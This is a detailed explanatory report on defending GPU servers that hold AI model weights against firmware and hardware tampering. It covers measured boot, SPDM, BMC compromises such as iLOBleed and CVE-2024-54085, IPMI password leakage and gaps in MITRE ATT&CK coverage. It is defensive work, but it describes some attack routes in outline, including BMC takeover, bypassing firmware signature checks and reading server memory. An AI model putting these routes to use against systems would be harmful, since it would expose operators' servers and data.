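Secure Boot stops unsigned code, but it accepts old signed code with known flaws unless someone has revoked it. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) describes how BlackLotus, a Windows bootkit, replaced a patched boot loader with an older one that Microsoft had signed, and used a flaw in it to get past Secure Boot. The revocation list did not have room for all of these flawed boot loaders, so NSA advised against relying on it.

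For Linux servers, NSA suggested the simpler fix of removing the Microsoft certificate used to verify Windows boot loaders. NSA had also tried replacing all the standard certificates with its own. This blocked BlackLotus and similar threats before anyone had discovered them, but NSA thought it was too much work for most organisations. It may be more practical for a company with thousands of nearly identical Linux GPU servers than for most administrators, who look after mixed office networks.

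For System Firmware, MITRE adds that owners should move the root of trust into hardware and names Intel Boot Guard. With Boot Guard, the manufacturer permanently stores the fingerprint of its key in the computer's chips, and the processor checks the first block of firmware against that key before running it. An attacker who rewrites the flash chip therefore also needs a valid signature for the new code. This protection depends on the manufacturer keeping its key secret. In 2023 intruders published files stolen from the computer maker MSI, and the security company Binarly found Boot Guard keys for some MSI products among them.

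### Measured boot, step by step

A TPM has a set of registers, usually 24, that start at a known value whenever the server restarts. Software can't write a value of its choice into the registers used for startup. It can only *extend* them, by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means writing one value after the other. Startup then goes as follows:

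1. The register starts at zero.
2. A small piece of trusted code takes the fingerprint of the first component, extends the register with it, notes it in a log and starts the component.
3. The first component does the same for the second before starting it, and so on up to the operating system.
4. Another machine, the verifier, sends the server a random number. The TPM signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip.
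5. The verifier recalculates the value from the log. If its result matches the signed one, the log is complete, and the verifier compares each fingerprint in it with an approved list.

The random number prevents the server from sending an old report again.

In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, the "hash" is the remainder on division by 97, and the three components have fingerprints 42, 17 and 85. In the second column, someone has altered component 2, and its fingerprint is now 18.

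| Step | Original components | Component 2 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| Extend with component 1 | 0042 → 42 | 0042 → 42 |
| Extend with component 2 | 4217 → 46 | 4218 → 47 |
| Extend with component 3 | 4685 → 29 | 4785 → 32 |

Component 3 is the same in both columns, but the final value is 32 when it should be 29. Running components 2 and 3 in the opposite order would also change the result, to 68.

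The altered component can't avoid the record, because component 1 took its fingerprint before starting it. It could try to restore the register's original value afterwards. This is easy in the toy version. Extending 47 with an invented fingerprint of 02 gives 4702, whose remainder is the original 46, so the final result would again be 29. The scheme depends entirely on this being infeasible with a real hash. With SHA-256, a standard hash with 256-bit results, finding such a number would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

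### What a correct final value leaves out

A TPM records and reports measurements, but something else has to act on them. MITRE's example, in which "the TPM detects the change and triggers an alert", overstates what the chip does. NSA calls the TPM an "observer" that cannot enforce anything. NSA adds that a TPM shows a BlackLotus infection only after the next restart, because the malware arrives after the chip has recorded the current boot's measurements. If a company has no verifier to check its servers' TPM registers, nobody notices when an infection changes them.

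The verifier can also control access. NSA describes networks that check each machine's TPM report and block the machine from protected resources if registers 4 to 7 have changed.

The most important gap for a GPU server is that startup measures only some of its code. By convention, register 0 records the system firmware, register 2 the drivers that expansion cards supply for startup, and register 4 the boot loader. Register 2 may therefore record a network card's driver, which runs on the main processor, but not the card's own firmware. An attacker could replace that firmware and leave the driver alone, and all the registers would still hold their expected values. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, now also lets system firmware record a card's own signed measurements, but both the system firmware and the card have to support it.

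The guide *Device Firmware Boot* explains that the main firmware often plays no part in verifying a device's firmware. If the device keeps its firmware in its own storage, the device's policy determines whether anything verifies it. MITRE's mitigation for servers leaves this gap open, but *TID-113*, in MITRE's EMB3D catalogue for embedded devices, covers peripherals that load unverified firmware. MITRE cites hard drives compromised by the Equation group as a real case.

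Measured boot also doesn't detect a device that only copies traffic on a motherboard's buses, the shared wires that carry data between chips. Such a device sends nothing, runs no code on the server and appears in no inventory. Denis Andzakovic of the security company Pulse Security showed in 2019 that someone with access to a laptop's motherboard could read a disk encryption key as the TPM passed it to the processor. Encrypting that exchange or using a TPM built into the processor prevents this, but neither protects traffic on other buses.

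Like the baselines for detection, the approved value can be wrong from the start. If component 2 in the example arrived already altered and the company recorded whatever value it found, the approved value is 32. Manufacturers' values are easier to get for the system firmware's code than for its settings, which go into a separate register because they vary between servers.

Finally, the registers show which components started. They don't change if an attacker breaks into a genuine component after it starts and alters it only in memory.

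### Asking each part to identify itself

For cards, the nearest equivalent to a TPM report is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. A component, often the BMC or a security chip, asks the card for its certificate and sends it a random number. The card signs the number, which shows that it holds the private key belonging to the certificate. It then returns signed fingerprints of its firmware, which the component compares with the manufacturer's values.

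SPDM is already a published standard. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is at version 1.4, and DMTF has announced that ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have published version 1.3.1 and its companion documents as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. In December 2025, DMTF (2025) reported an addition that lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use protected functions.

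Products are some way behind the standard. Nvidia's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists support in the ConnectX-7 network card and the BlueField-3 DPU, over the channel that server parts use for management messages. Nvidia uses SPDM 1.1 to collect the measurements. The supported commands cover certificates, challenges and signed measurements, but not setting up an encrypted session. A successful check therefore shows that a genuine card with known firmware responded, but it doesn't protect what the card sends afterwards. A device on the connection could also relay the requests to a genuine card and return its responses.

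If the code on the card that takes the fingerprints is permanently built in and sound, altered firmware can't change the result. If that code has a flaw, or someone has extracted the card's key, the report can be false. A malicious release that the manufacturer signed and published would also match the approved list.

### Guidelines and open designs for resilient firmware

NIST set out what a well-designed part should do in SP 800-193. Regenscheid (2018), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, addresses both the companies that make computers and the administrators who buy them. The guidelines have three parts:

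- **Protection:** the part accepts only authenticated updates, and nothing else can write to its firmware.
- **Detection:** it checks its firmware before use and notices corruption.
- **Recovery:** it can restore a good copy from a place the attacker couldn't reach.

The firmware that needs protection extends well beyond the BIOS. *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, a guide to the subject, lists network cards, solid-state drives and BMCs among the parts with their own firmware. ATT&CK's mitigations most obviously lack a recovery measure. MITRE advises owners to prevent changes and to update, but its server entries don't mention keeping a protected spare copy of the firmware.

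Server makers commonly cite SP 800-193 in their security documents, and Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* still recommended it to server designers in 2026. It is a guideline, and NIST has no program to certify products against it. "Compliant" may describe only the motherboard and BMC while cards from other suppliers don't meet the guideline, so a buyer has to ask about each part. Researchers have also found ways around the root of trust in some BMCs that were supposed to check their own firmware.

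OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for a root of trust that covers a whole server, adopts the same guidelines. Caliptra applies the idea inside a single chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as an open-source block that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs and other chips. The block starts first and checks its own firmware. It derives a signing key from a secret unique to the chip and the fingerprint of the code it has loaded. Altered code produces a different key, which won't match the chip's certificate. Version 2.0 adds signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

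Caliptra can't be added to an existing chip, and chips take years to design, so many servers running in 2026 predate it. Buyers can read the design but can't easily confirm that the chip they receive matches it. A mistake in the code permanently built into the chip would remain for the chip's life, though open review makes it more likely that someone finds it before manufacture.

### Checking the server on arrival

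A platform certificate is a signed list of a server's parts, with models and serial numbers, that the manufacturer creates at the factory and ties to the server's TPM. On delivery, the buyer's software reads the parts and compares them with the list. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise offer these certificates for servers, and NIST demonstrated the method with several manufacturers in a 2022 guide, SP 1800-34. There don't seem to be public figures on how many buyers carry out the check.

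The method is good at revealing a swapped card, though an imitation could report the expected serial number. It does poorly against rewritten firmware, because the genuine card keeps its serial number. Some parts have no readable serial number. Repairs also make the list out of date, so someone has to sign an amended one.

People can also check seals, compare the board with photographs of a known good one, X-ray it, or read a flash chip with separate equipment and compare the contents. Only the last of these checks the firmware. Careful inspection is slow, so a company would probably inspect only a sample. If 10 servers in a shipment of 1,000 are altered and the company inspects 50 at random, it has about a 40% chance of including at least one altered server. Reaching 95% takes about 260 inspections. If only one server is altered, inspecting 50 gives a 5% chance. These figures assume that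 the inspector recognises every altered board, which is optimistic for a part the size of a grain of rice.

The next table applies the checks to the network card in a GPU server.

| Check | Another card in its place | Genuine card, rewritten firmware | Listening device on the board | Malicious firmware signed by the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured boot with a TPM | Only if the startup driver differs | Usually no | No | No |
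| SPDM | Yes, if the company recorded the first card's identity | Yes, if the card's built-in code is sound | No | No |
| Platform certificate | Yes, if the serial number differs | No | No | No |
| Opening the server | Perhaps | Only by reading the chip | Perhaps | No |

The checks complement one another fairly well, but the last column is empty. A buyer's main protections there are independent review of the manufacturer's firmware and limits on what any one card can reach.

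### From ATT&CK to NIST's controls

Many organisations choose their security measures from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* links those controls to ATT&CK techniques with more than 6,300 mappings, so a team can see which controls are relevant to a given technique.

The mappings for ATT&CK 12.1 seem to show a gap for Component Firmware. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1542 Pre-OS Boot* lists 19 mappings each for System Firmware and Bootkit, 21 for ROMMONkit and 25 for TFTP Boot, but only 1 for Component Firmware. That one is probably not a control, because the totals appear to include labels from VERIS, a vocabulary for describing incidents. The Center's separate page for Component Firmware lists a single mapping, the VERIS label "Rootkit". The Center's *T1542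 Pre-OS Boot Mappings*, which covers only NIST controls, lists 24 for TFTP Boot and doesn't include Component Firmware.

The newest set of mappings with NIST controls seems to be the one for ATT&CK 16.1. In that set, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1542.002 Component Firmware* still lists no NIST controls for the technique. It lists two VERIS labels and four entries, including hardware integrity checking, from the CRI Profile, a set of controls for banks. The absence of NIST controls is hard to defend, since SP 800-53 includes "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity" (SI-7), which MITRE's *Boot Integrity* (2019), in the version for industrial systems, lists as the matching control.

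ATT&CK gives only one mitigation for hardware supply-chain compromise, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195.003 Compromise Hardware Supply Chain* lists 14 NIST controls, including component authenticity (SR-11), provenance (SR-4) and acquisition strategies (SR-5). The list includes advice on suppliers that MITRE leaves out. It omits SR-10, the control for inspecting systems and components, although SR-10 belongs to the same family as those three.

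The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* excludes physical protection, maintenance, personnel and audit controls, and gives "put system in a locked room" as an example of what it doesn't count. Those controls would keep a stranger from connecting a device. Their exclusion probably explains why the center's mappings for ATT&CK 17.1 list no NIST control for Hardware Additions, only an item on equipment identification from another catalogue.

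The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a newer set for ATT&CK 19.1, but it gives only VERIS labels for these entries. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, acknowledge that tools usually stay tied to the ATT&CK version that was current when they were built, while MITRE issues two versions a year. In March 2026, the Secure Controls Framework, which combines many security standards into one, still used the 16.1 set in its *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026). NIST (2025) also revised SP 800-53 in August 2025, mainly on the security of software updates and patches, which is the only subject MITRE raises for Component Firmware.

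### What D3FEND adds

D3FEND, MITRE's NSA-funded catalogue of defensive techniques, includes the measure most needed against Component Firmware. *Peripheral Firmware Verification* describes collecting the firmware of a computer's peripherals, periodically or on demand, and checking its hash values. Like the detection strategies, this depends on a trusted baseline for each device. The parent entry, *Firmware Verification*, adds that a mismatch may mean tampering or just a different release.

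A reader who starts from ATT&CK may never get there. MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* connects the six mitigations as follows:

| ATT&CK mitigation | D3FEND techniques |
|---|---|
| Boot Integrity | Bootloader Authentication, TPM Boot Integrity |
| Limit Hardware Installation | IO Port Restriction |
| Limit Access to Resource Over Network | Network Isolation |
| Update Software | Software Update |
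| Privileged Account Management | Local and domain account monitoring, strong passwords |
| Audit | Local and domain account monitoring, system file analysis |

None of the six leads to firmware verification. Component Firmware leads to Update Software, which leads to Software Update, so the reader gets the same advice again. Adding Peripheral Firmware Verification to the row for Audit would fix this if MITRE also linked Audit to Component Firmware. ATT&CK's list of 44 mitigations would not need to change.

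## How well do the entries describe an attack on a baseboard management controller?

ATT&CK covers the break-in to a baseboard management controller (BMC) fairly well, because using a factory password or exploiting a flaw in a login page is much the same on any device. It covers the later stages poorly. None of the eight hardware and firmware entries mentions a BMC, and ATT&CK has no BMC platform. An analyst must therefore record altered BMC firmware, or a takeover of the server through its BMC, under entries written for other equipment.

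Public evidence of attacks is also stronger for BMCs than for network cards or GPUs. It includes a real implant and a flaw that the US government lists as exploited.

### What control of a BMC allows

A single BMC login gives access to the server's screen, keyboard, mouse, power switch and text console, according to *Lights Out*, an August 2026 talk by HD Moore, who runs the network-inventory company runZero. The holder can also start the server from a disk image sent over the network and install new firmware. These are ordinary features that let an administrator repair a server in a distant data centre.

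An attacker with a valid login may therefore not need to exploit another flaw to take over the server. They can restart it from their own disk image and read or change any unencrypted disk while the installed operating system and its security software aren't running.

Nvidia's security researchers tested a takeover of this kind on BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. After taking control of the BMC, the team used the remote console to change how the server started, and reached the operating system's command line without any user's password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but the team then showed that the BMC could turn it off by writing to the flash chip that holds the system firmware's settings. AMI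 has since patched the flaws, and Nvidia has published notices for affected customers.

Some BMCs can read the server's main memory directly. HPE's older iLO 4 controller has a 16-megabyte window into it, and the operating system can't detect when the BMC uses it. In 2019 researchers used an iLO 4 to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. On the Supermicro boards that Moore examined, such access is harder to get, and the IOMMU, which limits what each device can reach in memory, can block it. Where a BMC does have this access, it could expose model weights as they pass through main memory to the GPUs.

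An attacker can also use a server to take control of its BMC. On many servers, anyone with administrator rights in the operating system can add a BMC account or change BMC firmware through an internal channel, without a BMC password. A customer who rents a whole server from a cloud company has those rights. In *BMC&C* (2023), the firmware security company Eclypsium warned that such a customer could leave something in the BMC and use it against the next customer. According to Moore, some cloud companies disable the internal channel to prevent this.

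Owners may also be wrong about how a server's BMC connects to the network. Some servers have a separate port for it, but on others it shares the server's ordinary network card, so it sits behind firewall rules written for the server. A diagram showing a separate management network is wrong for servers with a shared card.

### What survives a reinstallation

A BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in its own flash memory, so they remain after someone reinstalls the server's operating system or replaces its disks.

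A firmware update may not remove an implant, because the BMC often installs its own updates and altered firmware can skip them. In *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* (2018), Waisman and Soler demonstrated a BMC backdoor that survived updates. Eclypsium says that removing an implant may take special tools and even soldering, depending on the manufacturer.

Some lasting changes don't alter the firmware. Moore found that on about four generations of one maker's controllers, a tampered backup of the BMC's settings could leave code that ran every time the BMC started and survived a reset. Comparing firmware fingerprints, the check that helps most against other implants, could therefore miss this code.

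### The iLOBleed implant

On 28 December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported malware inside HPE iLO 4 controllers and named it iLOBleed. The company had investigated several incidents since 2020. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* describes malware disguised as an iLO firmware module. When an administrator tried to update the controller, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and displayed a false new version number.

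The disguise could be spotted because HPE had changed the look of the iLO web pages in newer versions, so an infected controller could show a recent version number on an old-looking page. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* notes that Amnpardaz also published file fingerprints that other owners could check. Amnpardaz had seen the malware only in Iran.

The attackers used the implant to wipe the servers' disks, and set it to do so again at intervals so that a reinstalled server would also lose its data. Amnpardaz considered this a blatant mistake, because destroying data made somebody more likely to find an expensive tool. Someone copying model weights would have no reason to destroy data. The case therefore shows that BMC implants exist, but gives little indication of how many quiet ones there might be.

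Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established how they installed iLOBleed. They may have used an old iLO flaw over the network, or taken over the server first and reached the controller from there. HPE connected the malware to a flaw that it had patched in 2017 and said its newer iLO 5 was not affected. But Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* says an attacker might be able to replace iLO 5's firmware with an older, vulnerable version. Installing the 2017 patch before the infection would have closed one likely route. If owners tried to install it afterward, the controller could have reported success without changing anything.

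### How many controllers are exposed

Most BMCs support IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely. Version 2.0 has a design flaw that Dan Farmer published in 2013. During login, the BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password before the user has proved they know it. An attacker can then test guesses on their own computer, where account lockouts don't apply. A patch can't remove this behaviour, because the IPMI standard requires it. Owners can turn IPMI off, restrict network access to it, or use passwords too long to guess.

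Moore measured the problem by collecting 170,869 addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and probing each on 63 ports. Of the 126,151 that answered, 83,659 were BMCs. Another 27,796 were decoys that researchers and security companies run to attract attackers, so counts of exposed devices can be too high if they include decoys.

Of the hosts that answered, 40,634 used IPMI, and 24,129 of those sent out password-derived data before login. A smaller group of 697 allowed login without a password. A later table in the same talk lists 50,945 devices answering IPMI and 23,288 sending out the data, so the share that did so is 59% or 46%, depending on the table.

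Lava, another security company, published a lower count in July 2026. Nearly 25,000 of the 36,872 exposed BMCs it found gave out password-derived data (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*).

| | Moore, internet | Moore, company networks | Lava, internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMCs found | 83,659 | 130,430 | 36,872 |
| Gave out password-derived data | 24,129 | 61,817 | Nearly 25,000 |

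The two internet counts of BMCs differ by a factor of more than two. Lava may have counted mainly controllers that answered IPMI, while Moore also included those that showed only a web page or a newer management interface called Redfish. The number of leaking controllers is more useful to a defender, and two separate teams found about 24,000 to 25,000.

Moore's middle column is more relevant to AI companies, which presumably keep their BMCs off the internet. Controllers on private networks leaked more often (47% of devices, against 19% on the internet in the matching table). Moore attributes part of the gap to survivor bias, since the most vulnerable machines don't last long on the open internet. Lava also found ransom notes on some exposed interfaces. A private network keeps strangers out, but it can let owners postpone repairs for years, leaving old flaws for any intruder who gets in.

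Factory passwords add to the problem even when each server has a different one. Lava could recover HPE's passwords from the leaked data in under a minute and Supermicro's in about an hour, because their formats were predictable. Moore found 694 iLO controllers in use with their factory password, at 84 organisations. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware that HPE released for iLO 4, so someone had kept the software current without changing the password.

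Moore's team also looked for new flaws, using AI models to analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. It confirmed 123 findings, nine of them critical and 14 high severity. Twenty of the findings concern Lantronix and Eaton, which are better known for remote-console and power equipment, so the total isn't purely a BMC figure. Most of the 123 require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in the firmware of three vendors, do not. The team tested on nine physical servers, discarded most of its leads, and recorded 396 failed experiments, so the confirmed list is more credible than a raw count of suspicious code.

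Moore estimates that the new findings raise the share of devices on the internet that would let an attacker in without a password from 2.0% to 22.9%, and the share on company networks from 8.3% to 29.2%. These figures will fall as owners install fixes. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and the open-source OpenBMC among the affected products and withholds the technical details until vendors have had time to respond.

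### The first BMC flaw on the US exploited list

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in AMI's MegaRAC software that let an attacker bypass the login remotely. It has the highest possible severity score, 10. Eclypsium had reported another login bypass in the same software in 2023.

On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw listed there. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, lists 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product.

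The listing is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but CISA's catalogue doesn't describe individual attacks. The copy of its entry at GCVE, a public database of security flaws, marks use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown". It doesn't identify an attacker or a victim, or show whether anyone altered firmware after getting in. MITRE's evidence rule requires documented use, so the listing supports an example under a login or network-entry technique much better than one under Component Firmware.

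### Firmware checks that needed three repairs

BMCs usually check a manufacturer's signature before installing new firmware. In January 2025 Supermicro patched a flaw, found by Nvidia's researchers, that let someone with administrator access to the BMC get altered firmware past the check. The security company Binarly then found a way around the patch. In September 2025, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that bypass and a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. In each case, the check relied partly on information inside the uploaded file.

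One of those boards had a root of trust, but Binarly found that it checked only the first part of the BMC's startup code, so an altered operating system kernel, which loads later, still ran.

Supermicro's second round of fixes failed too. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that the January 2026 patches worked, and that he could not install older, vulnerable versions over them. Ivanov was still concerned because Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys and because, on one board, the new checks ran inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could perhaps switch them off.

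CISA's September 2025 assessment of one of these flaws, included in GCVE (2025), recorded no known exploitation and a "total" technical impact. An attacker also needs administrator access first, so a strong BMC password and a closed network would have protected most owners. However, MITRE's only mitigation for Component Firmware is to update regularly. A company that updated in January 2025 and did nothing more would have remained exposed for a year.

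Moore lists weaknesses in the firmware checks of several other vendors, but also reports that altering a BMC's firmware is hard even for an attacker who controls the BMC, and that exploiting a flaw to get from there into the server is harder still. Attackers may not bother, since the remote console already gives them a way into the server.

### One compromise, stage by stage

Suppose an attacker reaches the BMC of a GPU server, logs in, changes its firmware and uses it to control the server. The table lists the closest Enterprise entries in ATT&CK v20.

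| Stage | What the attacker does | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network entry | Exploits a BMC that is reachable from the internet | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Good |
| Network entry | Exploits a BMC from inside the company's network | Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Good |
| Login | Uses the factory password | Default Accounts (T1078.001) | Good |
| Login | Collects password-derived data before logging in | Exploitation for Credential Access (T1212) | By stretching |
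| Login | Works out the password from that data | Password Cracking (T1110.002) | Good |
| Firmware change | Installs altered BMC firmware | Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Partial |
| Firmware change | Leaves code among the BMC's settings | RC Scripts (T1037.004) | By stretching |
| Control of the host | Uses the remote console | Remote Access Hardware (T1219.003) | By stretching |
| Control of the host | Starts the server from another disk image | Pre-OS Boot (T1542) | By stretching |
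| Control of the host | Reads the server's main memory | No clear match | None |
| Control of the host | Turns the server off or wipes its disks | System Shutdown/Reboot (T1529), Disk Wipe (T1561) | Good |

T1190 and T1210 cover network entry through a flaw such as CVE-2024-54085 well. The entry that applies depends on where the attacker was, so attacks on the same flaw in the same BMC can be recorded under different numbers. T1190 belongs to Initial Access and T1210 to Lateral Movement, meaning movement from one computer to another.

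Default Accounts suits logins with factory passwords, since MITRE intends it to include accounts preset on equipment. T1212 fits the leaked password data less well, because it covers exploiting software flaws to get credentials, and a BMC that gives out this data is following the IPMI standard. AS-REP Roasting (T1558.004) covers a very similar weakness, in which a login server gives password-derived data to someone who hasn't proved their identity, but that entry is specific to Kerberos, the Windows login protocol.

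MITRE defines Component Firmware broadly enough to include changes to a BMC's firmware. However, the platforms and logs listed in the entry are those of the server's own operating system, and firmware that arrives through the management port bypasses it. System Firmware fits worse, because MITRE describes it as the BIOS or UEFI.

Modify System Image (T1601) is in some ways a better description than either, because it covers systems that display a false version number, as iLOBleed did. But MITRE restricts it to network devices. RC Scripts, which covers code that runs when a Unix-like system starts, would suit the altered settings only if the analyst treats the BMC as a separate Linux computer. Many BMCs run Linux, but HPE's iLO doesn't.

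**Control of the host.** The closest entry to a BMC's remote console is in MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025), which covers devices such as TinyPilot and PiKVM. Someone connects one of these small boxes to a computer to operate its keyboard and screen remotely. A BMC does the same job, but the manufacturer builds it in, so nobody has to install anything.

The difference affects detection. The strategy for that entry, MITRE's *Detect Remote Access via USB Hardware (TinyPilot, PiKVM)* (2025), looks for newly attached devices. A BMC's virtual keyboard has usually been present since the server started, so using it doesn't trigger an alert for a new device. If the attacker attaches a virtual disk while the operating system is running, the kernel may report a new USB drive, and a team could catch that. If the attacker restarts the server from that disk, the installed operating system isn't running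 and can't report it.

Direct Cloud VM Connections (T1021.008) covers attackers who log in to rented virtual machines through the cloud provider's console, which is similar to a BMC console. MITRE has no equivalent entry for the console of a physical server.

Of the 11 rows, five fit well, and four of those are in the first two stages. The rows on changed firmware and control of the host cover what makes a BMC different from other computers, and among them only the destructive actions fit well. An attacker who wants to copy model weights and remain unnoticed would avoid those actions. Copying a terabyte over a common one-gigabit management port would take a little over two hours.

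### What the 2023 hardening guide asks

NSA and CISA published a joint guide, *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*, on 14 June 2023. In the announcement, Neal Ziring, technical director of NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, says that organisations frequently overlook the security of these controllers (NSA, 2023). CISA (2023) makes the same point about passwords, firmware updates and network separation.

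Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* lists the agencies' recommendations. Owners should change factory passwords as soon as possible and give each administrator a separate account if the BMC supports it. They should put BMCs on an isolated network, limit which computers can connect, and block internet access except for updates. They should check for updates monthly or quarterly and follow the manufacturer's hardening instructions. They should also secure unused BMCs, because someone may connect one by accident.

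The guide also suggests regularly copying a BMC's firmware for inspection, which some security tools can do. Some BMCs report their integrity to a security chip, and the guide advises owners to watch those reports for unexpected changes. NSA and CISA warn that antivirus software, intrusion detection and even TPM attestation are ineffective against a compromised BMC. A server with a TPM doesn't necessarily record anything about its BMC, so they recommend moving sensitive work to hardware that checks both BMC and system firmware.

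For a company with model weights to protect, that last recommendation may be the most expensive, because it can mean replacing servers. The others mostly take staff time, because BMC updates come separately from ordinary software updates and most BMCs don't connect to a company's normal system for managing user accounts. A company with 1,000 servers that spends ten minutes on each BMC every quarter would spend about 670 hours a year, more than a third of one person's working time. Automation can reduce this considerably, but the automation then holds the passwords to every server and needs careful protection.

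Updates are also easy to postpone. The agencies suggest installing them during planned downtime, but a GPU cluster that trains one model across many servers has little. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* also warns that BMC security can fall between the infrastructure team and the security team, so a company may first have to decide which team is responsible.

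Moore's more recent advice is stricter, starting with turning IPMI off and using only Redfish, though Redfish also has flaws. Moore also recommends disabling the internal channel between the operating system and the BMC, which may break monitoring or update tools that use it. The advice also includes giving each BMC its own network segment where possible, because on a shared management network an attacker who controls one BMC can use it to attack the rest. Eclypsium notes that data centres tend to buy many identical servers, so one flaw may work on all of them.

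In the same week the guide came out, CISA ordered federal agencies to take management interfaces off the internet or put separate access controls in front of them. Private companies don't have to follow either document.

ATT&CK has mitigations for most of this, including password policies, network restrictions and privileged account management, but MITRE doesn't link them to Component Firmware. Owners who only update firmware can leave a controller exposed, as with the 269 iLO controllers that had HPE's last firmware but also a factory password.

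### Would a BMC platform help?

There is a reasonable case for leaving ATT&CK as it is. MITRE sorts attacks by behaviour, and using a stolen password is the same behaviour on any device. If every device with its own operating system counted, the list of platforms would include power units, remote-console boxes and storage systems, and each would need its own analytics. The existing entries already recommend the defences that matter most for a BMC, which are ordinary ones. MITRE also covers specialised equipment elsewhere, in EMB3D and in a threat matrix for embedded systems that has its own version of the stolen-account technique.

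This works if the analyst already has BMCs in mind. As with System Firmware, a team that filters the catalogue for Linux can end up with a misleading chart. The team might collect good logs from its public web servers and mark T1190 as covered, even though those logs contain nothing from BMCs. Because ATT&CK has no BMC platform, MITRE has no natural place for an analytic listing which BMC events to collect. Nvidia advises companies to include BMC logins, settings and firmware changes in their normal logging.

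MITRE has added a comparable system to ATT&CK before. It added ESXi, VMware's software for running virtual machines, in v17 in 2025, as Robertson and Pennington describe in their post on that release. Like a BMC, an ESXi server sits beneath the systems a company normally monitors, and whoever controls it controls everything above it. The ATT&CK matrix for ESXi includes seven techniques under Persistence and seven under Impact, many of them existing entries that MITRE extended to the new platform.

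Ransomware groups had attacked ESXi servers many times before MITRE added the platform, so there were plenty of reports to cite. By contrast, the public record for BMCs consists of iLOBleed, one flaw on CISA's list, some ransom notes and a few older ransomware cases. A full BMC platform may be premature by MITRE's own standards, even if the exposure Moore and Lava measured suggests more cases will come.

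MITRE could improve its coverage a good deal without adding a platform. It could name BMCs in the description of Component Firmware, add iLOBleed as a procedure example, and link the entry to existing mitigations for accounts and network access. iLOBleed seems to meet the evidence rule, since it is a real attack with a published analysis. The entry would still lack detection advice, which is the best remaining argument for a platform.

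Until then, an organisation can use MITRE's free Workbench software to add entries to a private copy of ATT&CK. Adding a BMC entry with the techniques in the table above would take an afternoon, but collecting the logs to go with it would take longer.

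## How well do they describe tampering with GPUs and network cards?

ATT&CK covers tampering with GPUs and network cards less well than tampering with BMCs, where at least the break-in resembles other break-ins. An analyst can put most cases under Component Firmware, Compromise Hardware Supply Chain or Hardware Additions. But none of these entries mentions GPU memory, which holds the model weights unencrypted and which a network card can often read directly.

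The technical defences are uneven too. Current GPUs reject unsigned firmware and can prove to another machine which firmware they are running. Network cards can reach some of the same data, but far less is publicly known about their security.

### The path of the weights

Suppose a developer serves a model with 2 terabytes of weights from servers with eight H200 GPUs each. Each server has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, so the model needs at least two. The weights get there in these steps:

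1. The server requests the encrypted file from storage, and the network card receives it. The card normally handles only encrypted data at this point, although some cards can decrypt storage traffic themselves to save the main processor the work.
2. The card writes the data into the server's main memory, where a program decrypts it.
3. The GPU copies the decrypted weights into its own memory over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the cards.
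4. The GPUs exchange data with one another, over Nvidia's NVLink inside a server and through the network cards between servers. While the model answers users, this traffic is mostly intermediate results. During training, or when the developer sends a new version of the model to its servers, it can include the weights.

Steps 2 to 4 use direct memory access (DMA), which lets cards move data without the main processor. The driver gives the card an address and a length, and the card moves the data and reports when it has finished. The card's firmware therefore controls which addresses the card actually uses. The IOMMU can block access to addresses that the operating system hasn't assigned to the card.

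GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory. The GPU makes part of its memory visible over PCIe, and the network card reads that memory and sends the data to a card in another server, which writes it directly into a GPU there. Neither server's main processor handles the data. Large clusters depend on this because it saves so much time.

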